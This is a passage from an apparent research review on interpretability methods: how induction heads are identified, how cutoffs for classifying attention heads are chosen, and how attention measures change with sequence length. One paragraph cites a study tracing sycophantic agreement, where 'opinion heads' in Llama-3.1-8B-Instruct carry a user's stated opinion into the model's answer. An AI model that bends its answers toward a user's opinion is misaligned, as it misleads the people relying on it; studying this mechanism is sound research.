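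Luger and colleagues had already found that the head tends to attend to places that don't belong together. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city.

The passage about the laugh describes a trip to Zambia and mentions Chikumbuso, a Zambian charity. An earlier head attends from "a" to "chikumbuso" and adds information about Zambia to the vector at "a". The later head responds to that information, as an induction head responds to what a previous-token head writes. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

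The replacement supports the explanation, but something else about Ivory Coast must also matter, because with the other 51 African countries the median attention on "a" was 0.27, well above the value for Zambia but far below 0.87. The 98% result also doesn't describe the head's general behaviour, because in ordinary text some of the head's strongest examples had no odd one out, and others weren't about places at all.

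### How much attention goes to induction in novels?

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* classified the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B on passages from four novels. Attention sinks took about 60% of the attention. Of the rest, only 1.7% went to the classic induction target (the token after the latest copy of the current token), or about 0.7% of the total. Another 1.7% of the non-sink attention went to targets matched by the model's middle-layer vectors instead of by exact tokens.

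This figure averages over all heads, including those that do no induction, and over queries with no earlier copy. It is a good estimate of how common the behaviour is in novels, but not of how well any one head matches the pattern. Head L18H0, for example, put about half of its non-sink attention on keys that followed a match.

To test whether heads give these keys extra attention, the paper divides the attention on each key by the same head's average attention at a similar distance. A ratio of 1 means no extra attention.

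| Tokens matched just before the key | All heads | L18H0 | L22H29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.71 | 20.7 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 3.80 | 176.3 | 7.8 |
| 3 or more | 4.6 | 147.0 | 8.9 |

The correction for distance matters because most heads attend more to nearby tokens, and writers often repeat a word soon after using it. Suppose a query has 1,000 visible keys, and a head spreads half of its attention evenly over the nearest 50. Each of those keys gets 0.01. If the induction target is 20 tokens back, it gets ten times the 0.001 that even attention would give it, although the head has not compared any tokens. The head's average at that distance is also 0.01, so the corrected value is 1, which correctly shows no extra attention to the target.

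A head can also score perfectly on repeated random tokens by always attending a fixed distance back. In two copies of a 25-token sequence, for example, the target is always 24 positions back. The correction can't detect such a head, because for every token in the second copy, the key at that distance is a target. Such a head is unlikely in a large language model, but it is a real risk in a small model trained on repeats of one fixed length. Varying the length of the repeated sequence solves the problem.

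In ordinary text, the type of token needs a control as well as distance. Many of the repeated tokens are words like "the", and the next token is often a noun, so a head that attends more to nouns in general could score above 1 for a one-token match. The average between types of token that Adler and colleagues use would help. A general preference for nouns is less likely to explain the much higher scores after longer matches.

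### Heads that choose the right context

When a token has several earlier copies, induction heads differ in which one they use. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, repeated a phrase from Shakespeare seven times and examined heads in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B. One head mostly attended to the latest repeat, another to the first, and a third to all of them about equally. A target pattern that includes only the latest copy would therefore miss some induction heads. When Saanum and Schulz scrambled the words of the third repeat, two of the heads almost stopped attending to it.

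In a larger follow-up, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, built sequences from chunks that contain the same tokens in different orders. A small version is

a b c | c b a | a b

The last b is at position 8. The earlier b's are followed by c at position 3 and by a at position 6, so the usual induction pattern counts both positions as targets. But the current chunk starts like the first one, and the next token should be c. The refined target is therefore position 3 alone. Two imaginary heads show the difference:

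| Attention at position 8 | Head that ignores context | Head that uses context |
|---|---|---|
| On position 3 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| On position 6 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Usual target mass | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Refined target mass | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Refined divided by usual | 0.50 | 0.94 |

Reporting both target masses shows separately whether the head does induction and whether it attends to the right copy. The last token of each chunk should not count if the chunks are in random order, because the context doesn't determine what comes next.

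In every model they tested, Saanum and colleagues found heads in later layers that learned to select the right chunk, while induction heads in earlier layers did not. The difference also appeared in English. In one prompt, the writer describes seeing the Alamo in San Antonio and visiting San Francisco, then says that after seeing the Alamo they realised how much they liked "San", and the model has to complete the name. A later head attended more to "Antonio", while an early head divided its attention about equally between the two names. The pattern held over 32 such prompts, although an association between the Alamo and San Antonio learned in training may have contributed alongside the context.

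Ordinary text has no labelled chunks. The closest automatic substitute is to require a match of two or three tokens, which would also pick out position 3 in the example. But this still misses some of the heads' choices. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context* compared a group of copying heads with a rule that always picks the copy with the longest match. In about a tenth of cases, the heads' choice gave the token the model predicted and the rule's choice did not. In nearly 80% of those cases, the tokens before the chosen copy did not match at all. For example, the heads completed "said the" with "sergeant" from "said my convict to the sergeant", hundreds of tokens earlier.

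### What each kind of text can support

| Test text | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated random tokens | The head can match exact tokens without help from meaning or grammar | How often it does so in ordinary text, and what else it matches |
| Real text shown twice | The head responds to repetition in meaningful text | Whether it matches tokens, words or meanings |
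| Sentences written for the test | A particular difference, such as the country or the context, changes where the head attends | Whether this is the head's main behaviour |
| Ordinary text | How much attention the pattern receives in that kind of text | Whether the head matches tokens or favours certain distances or types of word |

If a head scores high on random tokens but low on ordinary text, the first step is to score only the rows of the ordinary text that have a target. If the score is still low, the head may be attending to a different copy or to a looser match, and its strongest examples will usually show which. A head that scores low on random tokens but high on ordinary text probably depends on meaning, distance or word type, and calling it an induction head would need further evidence.

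## Where should the threshold for a match be set?

A match score is continuous, but calling a head an induction head is a yes-or-no claim, so it needs a cutoff. Researchers set cutoffs in four main ways, and the choice can change the number of matching heads about tenfold. In Pythia 1B, a language model with 128 attention heads, Xu found 33 heads that favoured the induction target more than chance would explain, but only 3 of them passed the fixed cutoff for belonging to the induction circuit.

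| Cutoff | Real case | Can it select no heads? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed score | At least 50 times the attention a key would get under even attention | Yes | The same score is easier to reach on some tests than on others |
| Top share | Top 5% of heads on each of two scores | Not with a single score | It finds heads even in an untrained model |
| Level above chance | The score that random attention exceeds 1% of the time | Yes | On long texts, very weak matches pass |
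| Effect of ablation | The score above which removing all the heads ends the behaviour | Yes | It depends on how well one test measures the behaviour |

### A fixed score

The simplest cutoff is a fixed amount of attention, such as the average weight of 0.3 on the first token that Gu and colleagues required of an attention sink. The same cutoff applies to every head, and it selects nothing if no head reaches it. But how demanding it is depends on the test. If the test repeats a sequence of two random tokens, queries in the second copy can attend to only three or four keys, so uniform attention puts an average weight of 0.29 on the induction target, compared with about 0.014 if the repeated sequence has 50 tokens.

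Xu's selectivity ratio corrects for this by dividing the attention on the target by what one position would get under even attention:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention on the target positions}}{1/(T-k)}$$

T is the number of tokens in the context and k is the number of target positions. Xu's induction test uses 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. Each contains a random pair A B surrounded by filler and ends with a second A, so the only target is B and the denominator is 1/255.

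Xu applies three cutoffs to this ratio. A head needs 30× to be classed under one of six patterns, 50× to count as part of the induction circuit and 100× to count as part of the previous-token circuit. Xu sets the last cutoff higher because previous-token ratios tend to be higher. Higher ratios are a reason to expect more heads to pass a given cutoff, but they don't show that heads between 50× and 100× do something else. In Pythia 1B, raising the cutoff from 50× to 100× reduces the previous-token circuit from 13 heads to 8.

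The printed formula can't have produced all of Xu's results. Attention never exceeds 1, so the ratio can't exceed 255, but Xu reports 681× for one induction head and almost 100 million for one previous-token head. Elsewhere in the paper, Xu divides by the attention measured on the other positions, which would explain the high values. With that denominator, a head whose attention on the target rises from 0.999 to 0.999999 gets a ratio a thousand times higher, although it has hardly changed.

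The two versions also require different amounts of attention on the target:

| Cutoff | Printed formula | Measured attention on the other positions |
|---|---|---|
| 30× | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 50× | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 100× | 0.39 | 0.28 |

The right-hand column counts the first token among the other positions. If the calculation leaves it out, a head with 0.9 of its attention on the first token needs only 0.016 on the target to reach 50×. A paper that reports selectivity should specify which positions are in the denominator and how long the text is, because the ratio depends on both.

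A head can pass more than one fixed cutoff. Head L11H14 in Pythia 410M has a ratio of 287× for the first token and 124× for the induction target. Removing this head alone halves the model's accuracy on the induction test, but classing heads by their highest ratio would make it a first-token head. Xu therefore decides circuit membership by applying the 50× cutoff to every head's induction ratio, even when another pattern is stronger.

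### A top share of the heads

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* uses a percentile threshold. The study identifies "opinion heads", which carry a user's stated opinion towards the model's answer, and tests whether they are just induction heads that copy the user's words. It scores each head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for prefix matching and copying. The copying score measures how much the head's output favours the correct next token over 512 random tokens. A head counts as an induction head if it is above the 95th percentile on both scores. Seven of the 1,024 heads qualified, and none of the ten strongest opinion heads was among them.

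Requiring two scores matters because a percentile cutoff on one score always selects some heads. The top 5% of 1,024 heads is 51 heads, even if the model has random weights and attends almost evenly to everything. A cutoff on both scores can select none, but it usually selects a few even by chance. If the scores were unrelated, an average of 2.5 heads would be in the top 5% on both, and the chance of seven or more would be about 1%. So the seven heads probably didn't all pass by chance, but two or three of them could have.

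The exact cutoff hardly affects the study's conclusion. All ten opinion heads have copying scores close to zero, so any reasonable cutoff on copying would exclude them.

Percentiles are a poor way to count heads because the researcher decides the count in advance. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) defines induction heads as the top 3% of heads by attention from the end of a prompt to the labels of its worked examples. In Llama3-8B, which also has 1,024 heads, that gives about 30 induction heads, compared with seven in the sycophancy study. The models are closely related, so most of the difference probably comes from the definitions.

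A fixed rank cutoff has the same problem. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* takes the ten highest-scoring previous-token heads and the ten highest-scoring induction heads in GPT-2 small, and labels those without a label from earlier work. L10H7 has a high induction score but keeps its earlier label, so the list of labelled induction heads omits a high scorer.

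### Do the conclusions survive a different percentage?

Yang and colleagues tested this for two other kinds of head. They study how a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, such as film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative". A task-recognition head's output points towards the set of possible labels, while a task-learning head's output favours the correct label over the others. They normally use the top 3% of heads for each kind, but they repeated their experiments at every whole percentage from 1% to 10%, or about 10 to 100 heads in Llama3-8B.

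Their conclusions held across the range. Removing task-learning heads reduced accuracy but had little effect on whether the model recognised the task, while removing task-recognition heads damaged both. They also added the average output of the selected heads to prompts without examples. Accuracy improved as they included more task-recognition heads, up to about 7%, but including more task-learning heads didn't help.

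The results changed gradually with the percentage, which suggests that many heads contribute to different degrees and that 3% is not a special cutoff. This supports claims about the group much more than it supports a claim that a head at 2.9% is a task-recognition head and one at 3.1% is not. Yang and colleagues also chose the heads in this sweep by the heads' outputs, and induction heads chosen by their attention might be more or less sensitive to the percentage.

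### A level above chance

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* simulated random attention to set a chance level, because it trained small models on very short contexts. With only four tokens to attend to, a head can get a high prefix-matching score without having learned anything. The chance level is the score that random attention exceeds only 1% of the time, which was 0.72 for contexts of 4 tokens, 0.35 for 8 and 0.16 for 16. The paper concluded that models trained on contexts this short had not formed induction heads.

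A simple formula gives the cutoff for a single query. Suppose the query sees n keys, and every possible way of dividing its attention is equally likely (a uniform Dirichlet distribution). The probability that the target gets more than x is

$$P(\text{weight on target} > x) = (1-x)^{n-1}$$

Setting this to 0.01 and solving for x gives

$$x = 1 - 0.01^{1/(n-1)}$$

For n = 4, the cube root of 0.01 is 0.215, so the cutoff is 0.785.

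| Context | Cutoff for one query that sees the whole context | Queries in the score | Published cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.785 | 2 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 0.482 | 4 | 0.35 |
| 16 | 0.264 | 8 | 0.16 |

The published cutoffs are lower because the prefix-matching score is an average over the second half of the sequence. A single query scores high by chance fairly often, but a high average requires several queries to do so at once. In a context of 4, the two queries see three and four keys. If they are independent, the probability that their average exceeds x is $3.2(1-x)^5$ for any x of at least 0.5, which gives a cutoff of 0.68. The simulated 0.72 is therefore slightly high. For contexts of 8 and 16, the same assumptions give about 0.34 and 0.16, in line with the published values.

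Averaging over more queries lowers the cutoff further. It is only about 0.019 in the paper's usual test, which shows 50 tokens twice. A head that gives the induction target 2% of its attention would then be significantly above chance, but few people would call that a match. Comparison with chance can show that a head's preference for the target is real, but a separate minimum is needed to establish that it is large.

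### Testing a thousand heads at once

At a 1% significance level, about one in a hundred uninformative heads will pass. In a model with 1,024 heads, that is about ten expected false positives. Correlation between the heads' scores doesn't change this expected number. Ten false positives matter little if 200 heads pass, but if only 12 pass, most of them could be false positives. Testing every head for six patterns, as Xu does, raises the expected number to about 61.

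The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false positive below 1% among 1,024 heads, each head has to pass at a level of about 0.00001. On long tests, this raises the cutoff only slightly. With 50 tokens shown twice, the cutoff for random attention rises from about 0.019 to about 0.024.

The correction matters more on short tests. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads* follows the best score among a model's 16 heads. If a single random head would exceed a cutoff 1% of the time, the best of 16 would exceed it about 15% of the time. For a context of 4, the corrected cutoff would be about 0.82 instead of 0.68. The correction doesn't weaken the paper's conclusion, because it would only make it harder for the short-context models to qualify.

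Xu acknowledges the problem of testing many patterns and proposes first narrowing the search using a measure of how varied each head's outputs are. Xu's main induction results lack this protection because they come from testing every head. In Pythia 410M, narrowing the search to the 30 heads that the measure ranked highest would have kept only 3 of the 11 heads that passed 50×.

### Is random attention the right comparison?

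Random attention is a sensible baseline for testing whether a head has learned anything. But it can't rule out trained heads that score highly by always attending a fixed distance back. For example, if a 4-token context consists of a two-token sequence shown twice, the induction target is always the previous token, so a previous-token head would score a perfect 1 and pass any cutoff based on random attention.

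Random weights have the same limitation. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces* measures how much the directions used by two heads' weight matrices overlap, on a scale from 0 (none) to 64 (complete) in GPT-2 small. For random matrices, its formula gives an average overlap of 5.33 with a standard deviation of 0.11. Two heads with an overlap of 6 would therefore be about six standard deviations above chance, even though 6 is less than a tenth of the maximum. The paper warns against using random matrices for significance tests and recommends a baseline built from the trained weights.

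For attention patterns, a better baseline is the same trained head with the wrong targets. Xu does this by replacing the induction target with a random position, 500 times per model, and taking the 99th percentile of the resulting ratios. This preserves how concentrated each head is and how much attention it gives to a sink. In the three models with about a billion active parameters, these numbers of heads exceeded the baseline:

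| Model | Heads | Above the random-target baseline | At 50× or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 33 | 3 |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 12 | 3 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 256 | 70 | 4 |

If no head favoured the induction target, only one to three heads per model should exceed the baseline, so most of these preferences are real. But only about five of the 500 draws fall above the 99th percentile, so the cutoff itself is uncertain. There are also far too few draws to estimate the much stricter cutoff needed to correct for 256 heads.

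Random positions still leave distance and word type uncontrolled, so the wrong targets should resemble the real ones in both.

### A cutoff based on ablation

Xu's 50× cutoff comes from an experiment on Pythia 410M. Removing the 8 heads with a ratio of at least 100× reduced accuracy on the induction test from 3.7% to 0.10%, and removing all 11 heads above 50× reduced it to zero. Xu then used 50× for three other models, and later checked it by removing all heads above 2×, 10×, 30×, 50× and 100× in each. The table gives the number of correct answers on the 2,000 sequences.

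| Model | Correct before | Heads at 50× or more | Correct without them | Share of the effect captured at 50× | Cutoff supported by the model's own sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 81 | 3 | 5 | 94% | 10× to 30× (11 to 6 heads) |
| OLMo 1B | 20 | 3 | 1 | 95% | 100× (2 heads) |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 96 | 4 | 0 | 100% | 30× to 50× (4 heads) |

A threshold of 50× is too strict for Pythia 1B. Removing the three heads above it leaves five correct answers, removing the six heads above 30× leaves one, and removing the 11 heads above 10× leaves none. Xu suggests that the heads between 10× and 50× probably combine induction with attention to the first token. In OLMo 1B, two heads with ratios above 100× account for almost the whole effect, so 50× is more lenient than necessary.

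An ablation-based cutoff has the advantage over the others of tying the score to the model's behaviour. But the percentages from these sweeps are less precise than they look, because the models solve very few of the sequences even with every head intact. The case for three extra heads in Pythia 1B rests on four answers. In OLMo 1B, removing two heads leaves one correct answer out of 20, so accuracy can barely fall further and the test can show almost nothing about whether weaker heads contribute. A test that the intact model usually passes would be much more informative.

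Removing unrelated heads can also have a large effect. As a control for the 11-head set in Pythia 1B, Xu removed random heads instead, matching the set's number of heads in each layer. Across nine random choices, accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 36.05%, compared with 4.05% for the intact model. Xu could not find a consistent explanation. The controls varied much less in OLMo 1B, where accuracy stayed between 0.75% and 1.95%. Xu recommends at least five random choices when the control has a large or unexpected effect. Using several every time would be safer, because a single choice can't show how much the results vary.

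If researchers lower the cutoff until ablating the matching heads ends the behaviour, that ablation is not independent evidence for the heads. Xu's original use of 50× avoids this problem because the cutoff came from one model and the test used others. Researchers who tune the cutoff to each model need new sequences for the final test.

### When to report more than a yes or no

A single cutoff is adequate when the scores have a clear gap. In a model with 51 million parameters, Xu measured attention from a question about a secret code to the place where the text first gave the code. Four of the 16 heads in the first layer had ratios of 42×, 43×, 76× and 95×, and the others ranged from 2× to 18×. Any cutoff between 19× and 42× selects the same four heads. Removing them reduced accuracy from 84% to 15%. The usual cutoff of 50× would have missed two of them. In cases like this, reporting the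 range of cutoffs that select the same heads is more useful than defending one value.

The sycophancy study reports a range of cutoffs that give the same result, though for a different measurement. It uses a cutoff of 0.1 on the effect of an intervention to find the layer after which the model retrieves its answer, and reports that using any value from 0.050 to 0.131 doesn't change the layer found in any of the three models it tested. Reporting this range takes one sentence and addresses the objection that 0.1 is arbitrary.

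When there is no gap in the scores, researchers should report the number of heads at several cutoffs, preferably with a histogram of all the scores. Pythia 1B has 3, 6 or 11 heads in its induction circuit at cutoffs of 50×, 30× and 10× respectively, and none of these numbers alone describes the model well. The full distribution is also better for comparing models, because a percentile cutoff would give every model the same share of induction heads, and a fixed cutoff could make a small difference in scores look like the loss of a circuit.

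A claim about a particular head doesn't need a cutoff. The head's score, its rank among the model's heads and its score on wrong targets are more informative than a match or non-match label.

A search for candidates can use a much lower cutoff than a final claim, because later tests can remove false positives but can't recover heads that the search missed. Xu recommends a cutoff of 2×, which is above the random-target baseline in all five models tested and keeps every head with a ratio of at least 10×. Xu says this leaves 21% to 38% of the heads to examine. That can't be the share for induction alone, since only 5% of OLMo 1B's heads exceed even the random-target baseline, so the figure may include heads that pass for other patterns. It therefore helps to count the candidates in the model being studied before deciding how many ablations to run.

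## How do the measures change with sequence length?

In a longer text, a head usually gives its target less attention, even if its preference for the target is just as strong, because more tokens share the same total. Some measures exaggerate this effect and others hide it, so a score at 100 tokens is not directly comparable with one at 10,000. Separately, training on longer texts seems to have the opposite effect, as it tends to make attention sharper.

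### Why a target loses attention

Suppose a query sees n keys. The target's score before the softmax, which researchers call its logit, is D higher than the logits of the other n − 1 keys, which are all equal. The softmax then gives the target a weight of

$$w = \frac{e^{D}}{e^{D} + n - 1}$$

If D is 5, $e^D$ is about 148, so the target counts as much as 148 ordinary keys. That is nearly everything in a text of 10 tokens and very little in a text of 10,000. Solving the formula for D gives the gap that a head needs to keep a given weight:

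$$D = \log\frac{w}{1-w} + \log(n-1)$$

| Visible keys | Weight on the target if D = 5 | D needed for a weight of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 9.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 11.4 |

Every tenfold increase in length requires a gap about 2.3 larger. A constant weight therefore needs a gap that grows like log n.

The target has the largest weight in every row of this table, so argmax accuracy stays at 100% while target mass falls almost to zero. In real text the other keys have different scores. A longer text is more likely to contain a key that scores nearly as high as the target, or higher, so argmax accuracy can fall as well.

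An attention sink can hide some of the dilution. Suppose the first token's logit is 8 higher than an ordinary key's, and the target's is still 5 higher. The target gets 0.046 of the attention at 100 tokens and 0.036 at 1,000. Its share changes little because the sink already takes most of the attention at 100 tokens.

### The proof that softmax attention disperses

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove a general version of this result. Let δ be the spread of the logits in a row, meaning the highest minus the lowest, and let θ be the temperature, a positive number that divides the logits before the softmax and is normally 1. Every weight in the row then satisfies

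$$\frac{1}{n}e^{-\delta/\theta} \le A_{ij} \le \frac{1}{n}e^{\delta/\theta}$$

If the spread of the logits stays below some fixed limit as n grows, every attention weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Veličković and colleagues call this dispersion. They prove that transformers have such a limit if the vocabulary is finite, the layers are continuous and heads can attend to the whole context. A finite set of token vectors is bounded, and each layer maps one bounded region into another, so the queries, keys and logits are bounded too.

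The text length at which dispersion starts to matter depends on the spread, and the theorem doesn't specify it. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, Veličković and colleagues measured an average spread of 5.7 in the heads of Gemma 2B and 5.8 in Gemma 7B. At that length, a head with a spread of 5.7 can't give any single token more than about 7% of its attention. But the largest spread in Gemma 2B was 14.8, which would allow a head to put half its attention on one token out of 2.6 million. The largest in Gemma 7B was 32.7, which would allow the same with 165 trillion tokens. Attention in these heads must also disperse eventually, but only on texts longer than anyone is likely to test.

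Veličković and colleagues also trained a small model with one attention head to name the class of the highest-priority item in a set. Each item had a random priority between 0 and 1 and belonged to one of ten classes, so guessing would get 10%. They trained the model on sets of 5 to 16 items. As the sets grew, the attention weights spread out and accuracy fell. Averaged over ten random seeds, accuracy was 98.6% on 16 items, 89.7% on 128, 53.8% on 1,024 and 12.4% on 16,384.

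Dilution is probably not the only cause of this decline. The two highest of n random priorities differ by 1/(n + 1) on average, which is 0.06 for 16 items and 0.00006 for 16,384. As the number of keys grows, the model therefore has to distinguish the highest priority from closer values, and the logit gap shrinks. Lowering the temperature when entropy was high sharpened the weights but raised accuracy on 1,024 items only to 57.7%. This is consistent with close priorities causing many of the errors, although the temperature adjustment was only approximate.

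### Can a different architecture prevent dispersion?

The proof depends on the softmax, which gives every visible key some weight. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, replace it with a function called entmax, which can give a key exactly zero. In the version they use, the weight on a key with logit z is

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{z}{2} - \tau\right)^2$$

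where τ is a threshold that makes the weights sum to 1. Against equal competitors, a target whose logit is 2 higher gets all the attention, whether there are ten competitors or ten million. With a gap of only 1, its weight never falls below 0.25.

In practice, competitors are not equal. Exact zeros alone were not enough in the experiments. The table shows accuracy on two retrieval tasks. In the recall task, small models learned to look up values by their keys in sequences of 64 tokens. In the passkey task, language models with 420 million parameters, trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, had to find a passkey in a long text.

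| Attention function | Recall, 256 times the training length | Recall, 1,024 times | Passkey, 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80.2% | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| Softmax, logits scaled with log n | 90.6% | 26.7% | 75.2% |
| Entmax | 66.8% | 9.3% | 1.2% |
| Entmax, learned scaling for each head | 99.0% | 95.3% | 97.4% |

Plain entmax did worse than softmax in one column and only slightly better in the other two. Scaling the logits with length helped both functions, as expected from the formula for D, and entmax with scaling did best. When Vasylenko and colleagues let each head in a language model learn its own scaling, the heads learned very different curves, and a straight line in log n fitted many of them poorly. A single length correction is therefore unlikely to suit every head.

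Applying the softmax to only the k highest logits also prevents dispersion. *DashAttention* (2026) proves this by showing that the entropy can't exceed log k. But attention can stay concentrated and still be on the wrong tokens. With k = 32, Vasylenko and colleagues' recall model scored only 6.2% at four times its training length, while the softmax model still scored 100%.

*Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues, 2026) corrects the head's output rather than the weights. The main task is to name the tokens missing from a list, giving each the same probability. A one-layer model can do this with uniform attention. Each token in the list lowers its own output score, so the missing tokens have the highest scores. On a list of s tokens, each contribution is weighted by 1/s, so the margin between missing and present tokens shrinks as the list grows. Zsámboki and colleagues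 prove that if the margin is at least C on lists of one and two tokens, and the contributions are suitably balanced, it is at least 2C/s on longer lists. The model therefore still ranks missing tokens above present ones on longer lists, but its probabilities become less accurate.

Normalising the attention output, which means rescaling it to a standard size, cancels the factor of 1/s. The earlier result on uniform attention in bracket models depends on normalisation for the same reason. In the experiments, models that normalised the attention output generally performed better on longer inputs in the missing-token, maximum-finding and bracket tasks. The benefit was clear for only one of the two other formal languages.

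"Resharpen" is a slightly misleading word, because normalisation can leave the attention weights exactly as diffuse as before. Normalisation also enlarges the target and any irrelevant values mixed into the output equally, so it can't separate them. It works best when the other contributions cancel or are themselves useful. A falling target weight is therefore weaker evidence of failure in a model that normalises its attention output.

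### How length distorts each measure

The head with a gap of 5 has the same preference at every length, so any change in its scores comes from the measures:

| Measure | 10 keys | 100 keys | 1,000 keys | 10,000 keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.34 | 2.51 | 6.40 | 9.15 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Effective number, exp(H) | 1.4 | 12 | 601 | 9,430 |
| Selectivity against even attention | 8 | 59 | 129 | 146 |
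| Selectivity against the other keys' measured attention | 148 | 148 | 148 | 148 |

The maximum raw entropy is log n, which rises from 2.3 to 9.2 across this table. Dividing by log n fixes the maximum at 1, but values between 0 and 1 still aren't comparable across lengths. A head that always attends evenly to ten keys has a normalised entropy of 0.50 at 100 tokens and 0.25 at 10,000, so it seems to become sharper. Over the same range, the normalised entropy of a head that always attends evenly to half the context rises from 0.85 to 0.92, which makes the head seem more diffuse. If the hypothesis is about a fixed number of keys, exp(H) is the better measure, and if it is about a fixed share of the context, exp(H) divided by n is better.

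The Gini coefficient is also higher for longer texts, even when a head attends to the same number of keys. For a head that attends evenly to four keys, it rises from 0.60 with ten visible keys to 0.96 with 100.

A fixed cutoff on target mass becomes stricter as the text gets longer. A head needs a gap of 4.6 to give half its attention to the target at 100 tokens, and a gap of 9.2 at 10,000. The head in the table would pass a cutoff of 0.5 up to 149 tokens and fail in longer texts, even though its preference stays the same.

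Xu's selectivity ratio has the opposite problem, because the even share it divides by shrinks as the text grows. These are the weights that a head with one target needs to reach Xu's cutoff of 50×, under the two versions of the ratio:

| Tokens in the context | Against even attention | Against the other keys' measured attention |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| 256 | 0.196 | 0.16 |
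| 1,024 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 8,192 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

Below 51 tokens, no head can reach 50× under the first version, even if all its attention goes to the target. At 8,192 tokens, a head can reach 50× under either version while giving the target less than 1% of its attention. A 50× cutoff chosen on 256-token texts therefore requires a different share of attention on the target at other lengths.

When the other keys have equal logits, the second version equals $e^D$, so its logarithm gives the logit gap $D$ at any length. When their logits differ, it still compares the target's weight with the average weight of the other keys. This makes it useful for finding out why a target's weight has fallen. Suppose a head gives its target a weight of 0.60 at 100 tokens and 0.13 at 1,000. The gap is about 5 at both lengths, so dilution accounts for the whole fall. If the weight at 1,000 tokens were 0.05,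 the gap would have narrowed to 4.0, and dilution would account for only part of the fall. The average should exclude any attention sink, which would otherwise dominate the result.

### Training length is a different variable

Lengthening the test text changes the conditions for a finished model. Lengthening the training texts can produce a different model.

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* trained two-layer models on contexts of 4 to 2,048 tokens. Judged against the chance levels described earlier, no induction heads formed at 4, 8 or 16 tokens. At 32 tokens they were very weak at best. More than 95% of the passages of 16 tokens or fewer contained no repeated pair of tokens, so they offered little to copy. The paper also varied only the share of passages with a repeated pair, at a fixed context length. A lower share gave weaker induction heads,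 and a share of 30% gave none. This is good evidence that short contexts prevent induction heads by removing repetition from the training data.

The paper shortened its repeated sequence to fit models with shorter training contexts, so the test changed along with the training context. It used the same test only for models with contexts of at least 100 tokens.

Context length also affected when induction heads appeared. According to the paper's fitted formula, doubling the context means the heads appear after about 35% fewer training updates but about 30% more training tokens, because each update contains twice as many tokens. If two models with different context lengths are compared partway through training, which one seems further along can therefore depend on whether the researcher matches updates or tokens.

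In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on sequences of 256 to 8,192 tokens, then measured each model's attention on held-out texts at five lengths from 512 to 8,192 tokens. At every test length, the models trained on longer sequences had more near-zero attention weights and lower attention entropy.

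The entropy result is the more convincing of the two. As printed, the formula for the share of near-zero weights divides by all the cells of the attention matrix, including the future positions that the causal mask sets to zero. With a cutoff of 0.001, a head that spreads its attention evenly would count as 50% sparse on a text of 512 tokens and 99% sparse on one of 8,192. Scores at different test lengths are therefore not comparable, and at 8,192 tokens an even head scores almost the same as one that focuses on a few tokens. Muhtar and colleagues found the same trend with cutoffs of 0.0001 and 0.000001, which don't have this last problem at that length.

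Muhtar and colleagues attribute the trend partly to the softmax, which they say gives more peaked weights over longer sequences. For a fixed logit gap the opposite is true. A more plausible explanation is that training on long texts rewards larger gaps. Imagine two heads, each of which has learned a gap just large enough to give its target 0.9 at the full training length:

| Training length | Gap learned | Target weight at 512 tokens | Target weight at 8,192 tokens |
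|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 7.7 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| 8,192 | 11.2 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Each head loses attention on the longer test, as Veličković and colleagues predict. The head trained on longer texts is sharper on both tests, as Muhtar and colleagues found.

Muhtar and colleagues' models differed in their number of training updates as well as their training sequence length. Each was trained on 5 billion tokens in batches of 256 sequences, so the model trained on 256-token sequences had about 76,000 updates and the one trained on 8,192-token sequences had about 2,400. The sharper attention in models trained on longer sequences could therefore partly reflect an earlier stage of training. Sharper attention also didn't always accompany better predictions. The models trained on 2,048-token and 4,096-token sequences predicted held-out text best, and the 8,192-token model did noticeably worse.

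### Designing a comparison across lengths

To isolate the effect of test length, the queries and the text just before them should stay the same. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) takes every input from the end of one of 100 passages and uses the last 16 tokens as queries. Longer inputs start earlier in the passage, so the last 8,000 or so tokens are the same at every length. For each head, the paper then compares each query's entropy with the same query's entropy in the shortest input. This pairing removes differences between passages that could otherwise hide the effect of length.

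Averaging over all the queries in a text would undo this control, because early queries see few keys however long the text is. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) cites earlier evidence that entropy tends to rise steadily along a sequence, and measures entropy only at the last token. Using the last 16 tokens gives more data while keeping the number of visible keys almost constant.

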